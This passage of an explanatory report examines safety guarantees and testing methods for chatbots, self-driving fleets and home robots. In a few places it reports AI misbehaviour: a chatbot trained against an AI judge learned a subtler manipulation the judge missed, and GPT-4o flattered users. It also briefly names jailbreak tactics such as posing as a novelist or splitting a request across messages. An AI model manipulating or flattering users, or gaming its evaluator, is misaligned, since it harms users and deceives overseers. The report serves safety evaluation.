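| Always the reply with the highest helpfulness score | 99.8% | 1.00 |
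| A mix meant to resemble deployed chatbots | 67.7% | 0.76 |
| Running total of risk | 5.3% | 0.67 |
| Filter that remembers earlier messages | 3.3% | 0.68 |
| Filter that sees only the current message | 2.7% | 0.67 |
| Shielded sampling | 2.7% | 0.67 |

The method was no better than a filter that checks one message when it planned only two turns ahead. When it planned seven turns ahead, only 1 of the 600 conversations reached the harmful stage, but the helpfulness score fell to 0.62. Planning is more useful when a chatbot has trouble reversing an attachment that has already formed, because a filter that waits for warning signs then acts too late.

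The designers set the helpfulness scores, giving encouraging companionship the top score of 1 and directing the user to other people 0.25, so the scores partly create the conflict that the experiment measures. The simulated users also moved through the same five stages that the software assumed. Even so, the software's best guess about the stage was wrong in 44% of turns, and in 5% of turns no reply passed the safety check. Picano and Niyato tested the cue detection on 177 real messages, but nobody has yet shown that the full method protects real people.

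The 5% tolerance also covers only the next eight turns. If a user faced a 5% risk in each of four eight-turn stretches in a row, the total risk would be about 19%. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day for months has thousands of turns.

### What anyone can guarantee about a conversation

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, thought that absolute guarantees of safety would probably be impractical or impossible because they would require a complete definition of safe conversation. They expected conditional guarantees to be possible. Given a model that predicts unsafe replies, developers could put an upper bound on the probability that a chatbot produces a reply the model classifies as unsafe.

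*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit on harm, and adds a probabilistic one. In a simple case of such a guarantee, if a classifier flags none of a chatbot's answers to 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, developers can be 95% confident that it would flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to prompts of the same kind.

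That statement is a real guarantee, but its conditions are much harder to meet than the braking assumptions for a car. The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, and users change what they ask. It also counts only what the classifier flags, which may differ from what harms people. Henderson and colleagues' hate-speech detector, for example, flagged a technical forum's discussions of "killing" a computer process. Missed harms are more dangerous than such false alarms. In the booking experiment, training against an AI judge produced a subtler manipulation that the judge was worse at recognising, so a bound based on that judge could improve while users were no better off.

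The guarantee is even weaker for a widely used system. A company with hundreds of millions of users would need a rate far below 1 in 1,000 for the most serious harms, and far more test prompts to demonstrate it.

Henderson and colleagues also warned that a chatbot that explores while talking to real people could cause a death. A frozen model avoids this, but retraining it on users' ratings brings part of the problem back. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Each release can change how people use the chatbot, and their ratings then shape the next release. Developers therefore have to re-establish a conditional guarantee after every update, with prompts and judges not used in training.

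Their view from 2017 has held up well, although the conditions attached to the guarantees now matter most. Conditional guarantees are most useful where software can check the condition exactly. A program can check a chatbot's claim that a flight is booked against the airline's confirmation, and block the message if there isn't one. It can also stop the chatbot from spending money without the user's approval. But no comparable record shows whether a sympathetic reply helped someone.

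## Allowing for people and machines that react

Guarantees about chatbots, cars and robots all depend on how other people behave. A guarantee about a chatbot no longer holds when users change what they ask. The following-distance proof assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than a set rate, and a shield needs a model of everything its surroundings might do. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), each driving rule ensures that the car itself acts responsibly, while the safety proof assumes that other vehicles do too.

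### How much to assume

Suppose a pedestrian is standing 2 metres from a car's path. The car responds in ρ seconds and brakes at a rate b, so at speed v it needs vρ + v²/(2b) metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in ρ + v/(2b) seconds. If the pedestrian needs at least T seconds to reach the path, the car can always either stop in time or get past first, provided that

v ≤ 2b(T − ρ)

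With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car's top speed depends on how the designer assumes the pedestrian will move. A brisk walk of 1.6 metres per second gives a T of 1.25 seconds and a top speed of 10.5 metres per second (23 mph). A sprint of 5 metres per second gives a T of 0.4 seconds, which is shorter than the car's response time, so the car can't pass at any speed. The designer could instead rely on a prediction that people standing like this stay where they are. The car then doesn't slow down, but the prediction will be wrong about a few of them.

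RSS uses a reasonable worst case, like the brisk walk. IEEE (2022) explains a standard that sets minimum assumptions about foreseeable behaviour, using the example of a pedestrian who might jump sideways into the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject a rule that would let a car change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust, because the car might never be able to change lanes in heavy traffic.

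### A robot frozen in a crowd

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot" problem, in which the planner judges every path forward to be unsafe once the surroundings are complex enough. Suppose people are standing in a grid, one per square metre. Every spot on the floor is within 0.71 metres of somebody, who could reach it within 0.44 seconds at 1.6 metres per second. A robot that allows for these possible movements has no safe place to go.

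People can cross crowds because others make room for them. Predicting each person's path more accurately doesn't help a robot 60 centimetres wide if people leave gaps only 50 centimetres wide. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) therefore concludes that a planner needs to model how people and robots jointly avoid each other.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Over about three months, they recorded 488 attempts by a robot to cross 6 metres of floor among diners. Their planner predicted the paths of the robot and the people together, and treated any combination of paths that brought them too close as unlikely. With about one person per square metre, it did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved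 unsafely more than three times as often, and a widely used reactive method failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot for safety, which probably affected how the crowd behaved. The diners also had to notice the robot before they could make room for it. They hardly saw the original version in a crowd, so the team gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

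### When people do not make way

People may cooperate less than such planners expect. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, studied 80 people at two sites. Pairs of participants built block towers at small tables in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot moved between the same tables. The robot weighed 24.5 kilograms at the Michigan site and 227 kilograms at the Toulouse site.

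The researchers scored how much each party did to avoid a coming collision, with negative scores for moving towards it. In Toulouse the robot averaged 0.183 and the people 0.024. In Michigan the robot averaged 0.032 and the people −0.041, so on average the people slightly worsened the conflict and left the robot to avoid the collision. They often ignored the small robot and reached around it, and it sometimes got stuck near a table. Stratton and colleagues suspect that robot size explains the difference, but the sites also differed in culture and participants' ages.

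More accurate predictions didn't improve the teamwork either. As prediction error fell, the people and the team as a whole completed fewer tasks per second. Teams also got more done with a robot that ignored people than with either of the two cooperative models. Accuracy on recorded paths is therefore a poor guide to how well a robot will work among people. The robots moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so these results don't show that a robot can safely ignore people.

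These findings are compatible with the cafeteria results, since a planner can expect some cooperation without expecting an equal share. Designers should also test what happens when the expected cooperation doesn't occur. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) trains some robots among simulated people who avoid them and others among simulated people who ignore them, then tests each group in the other's conditions.

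*Conformal prediction* attaches a statistical guarantee to predictions. Engineers measure how far recorded pedestrians strayed from their predicted paths, then choose a distance large enough to cover, for example, 95% of them. A new pedestrian will stay within that distance of the predicted path with about the same probability, but only under the same conditions. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, point out that changing the car's policy changes those conditions. For example, records of people crossing in front of a slow car don't show what they would do if it accelerated.

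Their method changes the policy in small steps and adds a margin for people's reactions. Suppose the radius is 1 metre, and a change of 1 metre per second squared in the car's acceleration can shift a pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 metres. If the new policy's acceleration differs from the old one's by at most 0.4 metres per second squared, the planner uses a radius of 1.2 metres until engineers have new data. The guarantee holds only if the starting policy is safe and the assumed limit on how strongly people react is correct. Somebody who panics and runs when the car comes slightly closer could exceed that limit.

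### Several learners at once

Other road users may also be learning machines. To one car in training, another car is part of the environment, so the probability of reaching the next state is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

where b is the other car's action and π₂ is its policy. Ordinary RL assumes that the left-hand side stays fixed. If π₂ changes during training, so does the left-hand side, even though the road and the physics are the same.

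Suppose two cars meet where their lanes join. Going first earns 10 points, a collision loses 100 and yielding earns nothing. Going is worthwhile if the other car yields more than 100/110 of the time, or about 91%. If both cars currently yield 95% of the time, both learn to go and then collide. Both then learn to yield, so both wait. Each car learns a good response to the other's old policy, but the other car changes its policy at the same time.

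A filter can prevent the collisions while the policies are still changing. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, built one from control barrier functions. Ordinary barrier filters check only the next step, so they may find later that no available braking or steering is enough. This one works as follows:

1. Every car broadcasts its position, speed and route.
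2. The filter predicts what would happen if all the cars braked to a standstill along their routes.
3. It accepts a proposed action only if that emergency stop would still avoid a collision afterwards, with a margin that doesn't shrink too fast.
4. Otherwise it looks for a similar action that passes the test. If it can't find one, it brakes.

Braking always passes, so the filter always has a safe action to allow, a property engineers call *recursive feasibility*. Each car also gets a fixed share of the amount by which the gap to its neighbour may shrink, so the two cars can choose their actions without negotiating. If the gap may shrink by 40 centimetres and the shares are equal, each car can close it by up to 20.

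Xu and colleagues tested the filter on ten policies that drove fast and crashed often, in simulations of a real roundabout and a real intersection. Without a filter, the cars had 1.39 collisions per kilometre. Filters that checked only one step ahead reduced this to between 0.25 and 1.22. Filters that checked for a full emergency stop prevented every collision.

The researchers then continued training each policy on both maps, 20 runs in all, with a penalty whenever the filter changed an action. All three filters based on an emergency stop kept all 20 runs free of collisions. However, 19 of the runs with one of these filters reached states that its guarantee didn't cover, so the absence of collisions didn't mean that its proof held. The share of actions that the new filter had to change fell from 13.7% to 6.1%. With the filter switched off, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre,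 down from 0.89 before this training. They therefore depended on the filter less than policies trained without such a penalty might.

All of this took place in simulation, and the proof assumes that the cars move exactly as the model predicts and that every vehicle cooperates, sharing its position and route reliably and without delay. In the final test, the researchers replaced all 1,264 human-driven vehicles in recorded roundabout traffic with controlled ones, and excluded periods with pedestrians or cyclists. Median travel time fell 14%, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, with no collisions, but the ride was much jerkier.

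The controlled cars saved time mostly by entering the roundabout sooner. Human drivers usually waited if a circulating car was less than 3.89 seconds away, while the controlled cars usually entered unless it was less than 1.39 seconds away. Entering with so small a gap depends on the other car braking at once. A car travelling at 8.8 metres per second is 12.2 metres away at 1.39 seconds. A human driver who took a second to react would have 3.4 metres left but need 6.5 metres to stop, even when braking at 6 metres per second squared. A policy that is safe among connected cars may therefore be dangerous among human drivers.

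### When every copy stops

Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake even if they never communicate. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a few minutes later another Waymo car running the same software hit it too. According to Waymo (2024), nobody was hurt, and the software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because of its unusual angle.

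An average failure rate doesn't show whether many cars will fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one car stalls a day, and ten or more stall on only about one day in nine million. If the failures have a single cause, all 1,000 cars stall together on about one day in 1,000. The average is the same in both cases, but the second fleet is far more likely to block a city.

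On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but their software sometimes asks a remote employee for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of these requests created a backlog and delayed responses. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. Wang's *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (2026) reports that the data Waymo gave the city show nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, so some cars may have stalled more than once.

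People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*.

A rough calculation shows how remote assistance that normally keeps up with demand can be overwhelmed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If each question takes a minute, they can answer 70 a minute. If every car asks once every two hours, they receive only 25 a minute. But if 1,000 cars in one city each need an answer after every ten minutes of driving, the assistants can keep only 700 of them moving, even if they help nobody else. At any moment, the other 300 will be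 stopped in the street.

Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so freeing them in the right order may require treating the fleet as one system. He also suggests that the cars could not have received any help without a phone network. Waymo says it is giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can "more decisively" cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. The cars should then send fewer questions to people, but this also removes some human checks.

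Baidu's fleet showed the same weakness on 31 March 2026, when over a hundred of its robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions but no injuries, and says a suspected system failure triggered the cars' safety stops. Stopping is usually a sensible fallback for one car, but a hundred cars stopping on busy roads caused much of the harm.

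### People learn the machine's habits

People's behaviour can also change as they get used to a machine. Suppose drivers cut in front of a test car once every 100 kilometres and it mishandles 1 in 10,000 of these manoeuvres, so it makes a mistake about once every million kilometres. If drivers learn that the car always gives way and cut in five times as often, it will make a mistake about once every 200,000 kilometres with the same software. People may also provoke a machine to see what it does, as some ChatGPT users did to test it for flattery. A child may step in front of a robot to make it stop.

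Over-trust is harder to notice because nothing seems wrong. Suppose a home robot spills a hot drink once in 10,000 handovers. Someone who watches the first 100 has only a 1% chance of seeing a spill, so most people will see no reason to keep watching. If an attentive person can prevent nine spills in ten, an unwatched robot that is ten times as reliable will spill drinks as often as the original robot with someone watching. A product's name can also encourage over-trust. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" still requires constant human supervision.

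These examples are calculated rather than measured. The Michigan and Toulouse experiments did measure how people behaved around a robot, but each pair took part for less than an hour, too short a time to show how habits develop over months. Designers therefore need to check after release whether people still behave as the tests assumed.

### The wrong answer in Austin

Human help can be wrong, even though companies often present it as protection against the software's mistakes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

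The car's software then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Waymo had already recalled its software over similar incidents. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

Seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but the report argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. That doubt is justified because the software asks for help when it is unsure, which is also when it is least able to recognise a wrong answer. A car can reject advice to drive into a wall its sensors detect, but to check the assistant's answer in Austin, it would have had to interpret the bus's signals, which is what it had asked for help with.

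The report also considers whether a slow connection contributed. Waymo says the typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for staff in the US and 250 for staff abroad. A stopped car can usually wait that long, and in Austin another vehicle passed the bus between the question and the answer. The more likely explanation seems to be that the assistant misread the image or saw too little of it. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, so outsiders can't calculate how often the advice is wrong.

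One improvement would be to let a single assistant make a car more cautious, but require two to agree before it passes a possible school bus. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 questions. But two people looking at the same unclear image may well make the same mistake, so the real rate would be higher. The rule would also need more staff, and too few were available in San Francisco during the power cut.

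### What a person at a distance can do

Remote help suits decisions that can wait. Waymo's assistants answer questions from the software but don't monitor the cars continuously. Only a US-based response team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told Markey's office that Tesla staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

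Neither arrangement could prevent a collision like the one in Santa Monica. A signal takes about 0.3 seconds to travel to a remote operator and back, and recognising the danger might take another second. A car going 17 mph covers almost 10 metres in that time. After the car hit the girl in Santa Monica, a remote assistant helped by calling 911 and later directing the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

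Remote operators have even less time to react when a home robot touches a person. Suppose an operator is steering a robot's hand at 0.1 metres per second when the hand presses against a person's chest. With the stiffness used in the industrial specification, 25,000 newtons per metre, the force reaches the 140-newton limit after 5.6 millimetres, or 0.056 seconds. If the video takes 250 milliseconds to arrive, the force could reach 625 newtons before the operator sees the contact. The robot therefore needs its own force limit that a remote operator can't override. The operator can still choose which cup to pick up, or show the robot how to free a jammed drawer.

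The robot also needs a safe way to wait if the connection fails. A wheeled robot in an empty room can stop, but a robot supporting somebody on the stairs has to keep supporting them. A storm that cuts the internet in a thousand homes could also lead to a thousand requests for help when the connection returns. Remote help may let a stranger see inside the home, so residents need to know when somebody is watching and be able to refuse.

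Conversations usually allow more time. A trained person can respond to a message about suicide within minutes, which is often soon enough to help, but only if someone reviews the message. For all these systems, designers can test whether a request reaches a person and prove that a machine waits safely under stated assumptions. They can only estimate how often the person will give the right answer, and that estimate needs to cover both busy and quiet days.

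## Testing before release

Measuring a rare failure takes many trials, and the worst failures are usually the rarest. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it gets through all of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After n trials with no failures, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

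### What a clean record is worth

If a home robot hands over a hot drink 300 times in a laboratory without a spill, its spill rate is probably below 1%. A household that asks for ten drinks a day could still have a spill every ten days on average.

Deaths on the road are rare. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death. A single death, regardless of fault, would raise the requirement to about 465 million miles. The required distance also grows as human drivers get safer. At the 2024 rate of 1.19, which NHTSA published earlier in 2026, 252 million miles without a death would have been enough.

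Kalra and Paddock made this argument in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would have needed 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would have taken 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Fleets are much larger now, and one that drove 4 million miles a week would cover 294 million in about 17 months. But a company normally reaches that mileage only after release, and would probably change the software several times along the way.

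A chatbot completes trials much faster than a car or a robot, so at the same failure rate it fails more often in total. If it gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation out of 100,000 and has 100 million conversations a day, it gives dangerous advice 1,000 times a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, testers would need 300,000 conversations with no dangerous advice. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

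The arithmetic also holds only if the trials resemble real use and don't repeat one another. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 driving scenarios, of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive. Fifty-two clean runs would seem to put the failure rate below 6%, but four clean runs show only that it is below 53%.

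### Setting a driving test

Testers can learn more from each trial by choosing difficult ones. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-stage test that outsiders could run without access to a car's software. The first stage resembles a human driving test and covers skills such as turning left across traffic.

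To test the skill of responding to a car that cuts in, the team took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic. For each combination of gap and speed difference, they calculated how hard the car behind would have to brake. They left out cases that needed almost no braking and cases where no driver could have avoided a crash, then sampled the rest, with more tests from the harder cases. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides in any attempt.

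In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation. It passed the tests for 6 of 14 driving skills. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere in 79% of runs. It also failed the left turn across traffic, even though it collided in only 2.6% of those runs.

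The confidence level for passing a skill depends on the assumption that a car that handles one case will handle similar ones. In the cut-in example, the team set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. This is risky, because Schester's merging car had one unsafe starting position between two safe ones.

### Searching for failures

Testers can use software to search for test cases instead of choosing them in advance. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to alter traffic scenes by changing other vehicles' speeds, when they appear and the car's own starting position. The network's reward is higher when its changes make the policy's driving more dangerous than in the original scene. The network also takes the current policy into account, because a cut-in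 that defeats a half-trained policy may be easy for a well-trained one to handle. Hu and colleagues use the altered scenes for training, but the same kind of search could be used for testing.

A search can show that a failure exists, but not how often it will happen. It can also find failures that no real driver would cause. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that drivers in simulated crashes often make no emergency response, whereas real drivers usually notice the danger and try to brake or swerve. The paper's generator, CrashSim, uses records of real crashes to guide the other drivers' behaviour.

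### Making rare events common, then correcting

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous events more frequent in the test, then corrects the estimated crash rate for the change. Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in 1 encounter out of 10,000, and the self-driving car hits it in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash per 500,000 encounters. Testers need about 100 crashes to measure a rate to within 20%, so ordinary simulation would take about 50 million encounters.

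Testers could instead make the car ahead brake violently in half of all runs:

1. In 10,000 runs, the car ahead brakes violently 5,000 times, and the policy crashes about 100 times.
2. Each crash gets a weight equal to the real probability of the braking divided by its probability in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002.
3. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, or 0.000002, which is one in 500,000.

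The estimate is the same and takes 5,000 times fewer runs, but it is correct only if the figure of 1 in 10,000 is correct. If real drivers brake violently twice as often as that, the true crash rate is twice the estimate.

Testers can also miss dangers that they didn't make more common in the tests. If the same policy also crashed once in 100,000 ordinary encounters because of an unrelated fault, that fault would cause five times as many crashes as the braking does. But the 5,000 ordinary runs would have only a 5% chance of including one, so the testers would probably report a sixth of the true crash rate.

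The second stage of Liu's examination applies this method to whole journeys in simulated traffic. At each step, software identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash, makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely and updates a running weight that corrects for the change. After about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashes once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Ordinary simulation could also have measured a rate that high, since it would need only about 33,000 miles to record 100 crashes. The method would matter much more for a car that crashes as rarely as human drivers, because ordinary simulation would then need about 33 million miles.

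The laps also revealed faults that nobody had listed. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes froze when another vehicle edged in, but only when the two were in certain relative positions. Its developers fixed this after the team reported it. Elsewhere, Autoware took its right of way and drove into vehicles that were clearly not going to yield. The simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the result excludes crashes that perception errors would have caused.

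Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adapted importance sampling to language models in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces a rare output more often, then use the original model's probabilities to correct the count. They tested this on two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion. The method estimates how often a model will randomly produce a given output, but not how often users will put the model in a situation where that output is dangerous.

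### Counting milder events

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so testers can measure their rates in far fewer miles. The table applies Kalra and Paddock's formulas to the 2013 rates they give for human drivers.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event needed to match it | Miles needed to measure it to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
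| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Human drivers had about 71 injuries for each death. A low injury rate is good evidence of a low death rate only if the self-driving car's ratio is similar. Suppose a self-driving car halves the injury rate to 38.5 per 100 million miles, but has one death for every 30 injuries because it occasionally fails to see a stationary lorry at motorway speed. It would cause 1.28 deaths over the same distance, more than human drivers did.

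Many people don't report minor crashes, and accounting for these raises the human crash rate from 190 to 382. A company can make its cars look twice as safe by comparing them with the higher figure, although the comparison is fair if the company records every minor crash its cars have.

Near misses are even more common, and they can reveal problems even when the car passes a test. In the crosswalk test, Autoware usually waited several seconds after the pedestrian had left its path before driving through, but in 6 of the 150 runs it waited less than a second.

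### Whether a simulator can be trusted

Most of these methods depend on simulation, which can mislead testers by missing a real fault or by reporting one that the real car doesn't have. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call these errors false confidence and false alarms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They reviewed 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests. Only 61 reported more than one of four families of measurements: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that shows only that simulated images look real doesn't establish whether the simulated car brakes at the same moment as the real one.

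*COLA* (2023) cites a comparison with road tests as evidence that simulation results transfer well. In that comparison, 62% of the behaviours that were unsafe in simulation led to real crashes, and 93% of the safe ones were also safe in reality. The remaining 7% is worrying for a release decision, because at that rate about 70 of every 1,000 situations that a car handled safely in simulation would have been unsafe on the road.

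The company Waabi measures the realism of its simulator by rebuilding real drives in it and measuring the difference between the vehicle's real and simulated paths, according to BetaKit's *Waabi develops realism metric to gauge reliability of autonomous vehicle simulators*. Urtasun (2025) reported a score of 99.7% in *Simulator realism*. She founded and runs Waabi, which devised the metric, built the simulator and calculated the score.

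Paired runs are a sensible test because they compare what the vehicle does, which matters more than how the scene looks. But a score based mostly on ordinary driving can stay high even if the simulator gets the few critical seconds wrong. Outsiders would need to see how the score changes in near misses, bad weather and unfamiliar places, and to help choose which drives Waabi rebuilds in simulation.

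Waymo's simulations are harder to check. Its Waymo World Model generates camera and lidar (laser distance) data for events that its cars have never met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. A paired run needs a real event for comparison, so it can't check these scenes, where generated simulation is most useful. Waymo says simulations made from real video are the most realistic, but it publishes no realism figure. It told Axios that its internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*).

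In the same article, Philip Koopman objected that this amounts to AI talking to AI, and asked, "Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, said companies were not doing enough testing to know whether these models are good enough. Urtasun agreed that companies should have to prove that a simulator is realistic before regulators rely on it. No independent body appears to certify these claims yet, and until one does, a company's realism score is stronger evidence about its methods than about its cars.

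Independent researchers face some of the same difficulties. Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00 in Michigan. However, Liu and colleagues adjust how often the simulated drivers make mistakes until the mix of crashes matches real statistics, so part of the agreement is by design. The comparison also covers crashes between human drivers, which are weak evidence of how people behave around a driverless car.

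Track tests can check a simulator's results with a real vehicle. At the University of Michigan's test site, a Tesla using its Full Self-Driving software encountered a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms and avoided both in all ten cases. From ten runs without a failure, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 26%. Testers can also add virtual traffic to a real track. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes altering a truck's lidar and camera data as it drives, so that the truck reacts to road users who aren't there. The tyres, brakes and delays are real, but the virtual traffic is only as realistic as the simulator.

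### Contact, falls and unsafe instructions

To test whether a robot's contact with a person is safe, testers can drive it into a force gauge mounted on a spring as stiff as the relevant part of the body. Thirty passes alone would show only that the failure rate is likely below about 10%, but the force readings can support a much lower estimate. If the 30 readings average 100 newtons with a standard deviation of 8, the 140-newton limit for the chest is five standard deviations above the average. If the readings also follow a bell curve, fewer than one contact in a million would exceed the limit. A learned policy can break that assumption by approaching a person in a way the 30 contacts didn't include.

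Testers can check a robot's balance by shoving it, changing the floor under it and cutting its power. Suppose they try 60 combinations of floor, load and direction, with five shoves each. If the robot never falls, they can conclude with 95% confidence that its average failure rate across those combinations is below 1%. For any one combination, such as a shove from behind on a rug while it carries a tray, they have only five shoves to go on and can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 45%.

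Even a research robot can fail too rarely for hardware trials to catch the failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for a policy on the four-legged Go2. At that rate, testers would need about 2,800 ordinary runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100, and 50 trials on the real robot would have about a 2% chance of showing any. The paper therefore uses importance sampling and gives every situation some chance of being tested.

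Unsafe instructions need a different test, because a robot can follow them without exceeding any force limit. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests whether the AI models that direct robots can judge if an action is acceptable. Some of its situations come from hospital injury reports. With the best set of written rules that the researchers generated, a model's answers matched human judgements about 84% of the time. The benchmark concentrates on difficult situations, so this figure doesn't show how often a robot would misjudge ordinary household requests. A correct judgement also doesn't guarantee safe action. A model may correctly judge that a robot shouldn't pour hot water on someone's hand, but the robot may still do so because it misjudges where the hand is.

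### Attackers, simulated users and clinicians

In adversarial testing, people or other language models try to get harmful replies from a chatbot, for example by posing as a novelist or spreading a request over several messages. An attack that works 1% of the time will probably fail if a tester tries it once, but someone who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Test results are therefore hard to interpret unless testers report how many attempts they allowed. The results also provide little evidence of how the chatbot treats users who mean no harm, such as the people GPT-4o flattered after an update.

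To find harm that builds up slowly, testers can have a language model play a user, such as a lonely teenager or a patient who wants to stop a medicine, for dozens of turns. A clinician or another model then grades the conversation. A company can run thousands of these conversations in a day without exposing anyone to harm. The weakness is that the designers choose how the users react, as in Picano and Niyato's simulations.

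Medical exam questions and simulated patients did not predict how poorly people would do with chatbots in a 2025 trial by Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues. The researchers gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. When given the descriptions directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a group who used any source they liked. Newer chatbots may do better, but a more knowledgeable model doesn't help a patient who leaves out the main symptom or misreads the answer.

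Clinicians can catch problems that a classifier misses. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians had reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult messages about mental health and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the type of problem. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. That level of agreement is enough to show a large improvement, but not to establish that a failure is rare. If reviewers wrongly object to 1% of harmless replies, and 1 reply in 100,000 is dangerous, they will raise about 1,000 false objections for every dangerous reply they find.

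A trial with volunteers avoids relying on invented users. If 10,000 people each had 30 conversations and none went wrong, the failure rate for similar people would probably be below 1 in 100,000 conversations. The trial would have to last months to detect dependence on the chatbot, and somebody would have to read the conversations. People in a crisis are also the least likely to volunteer, and a company could hardly justify recruiting them to find out whether its chatbot makes them worse.

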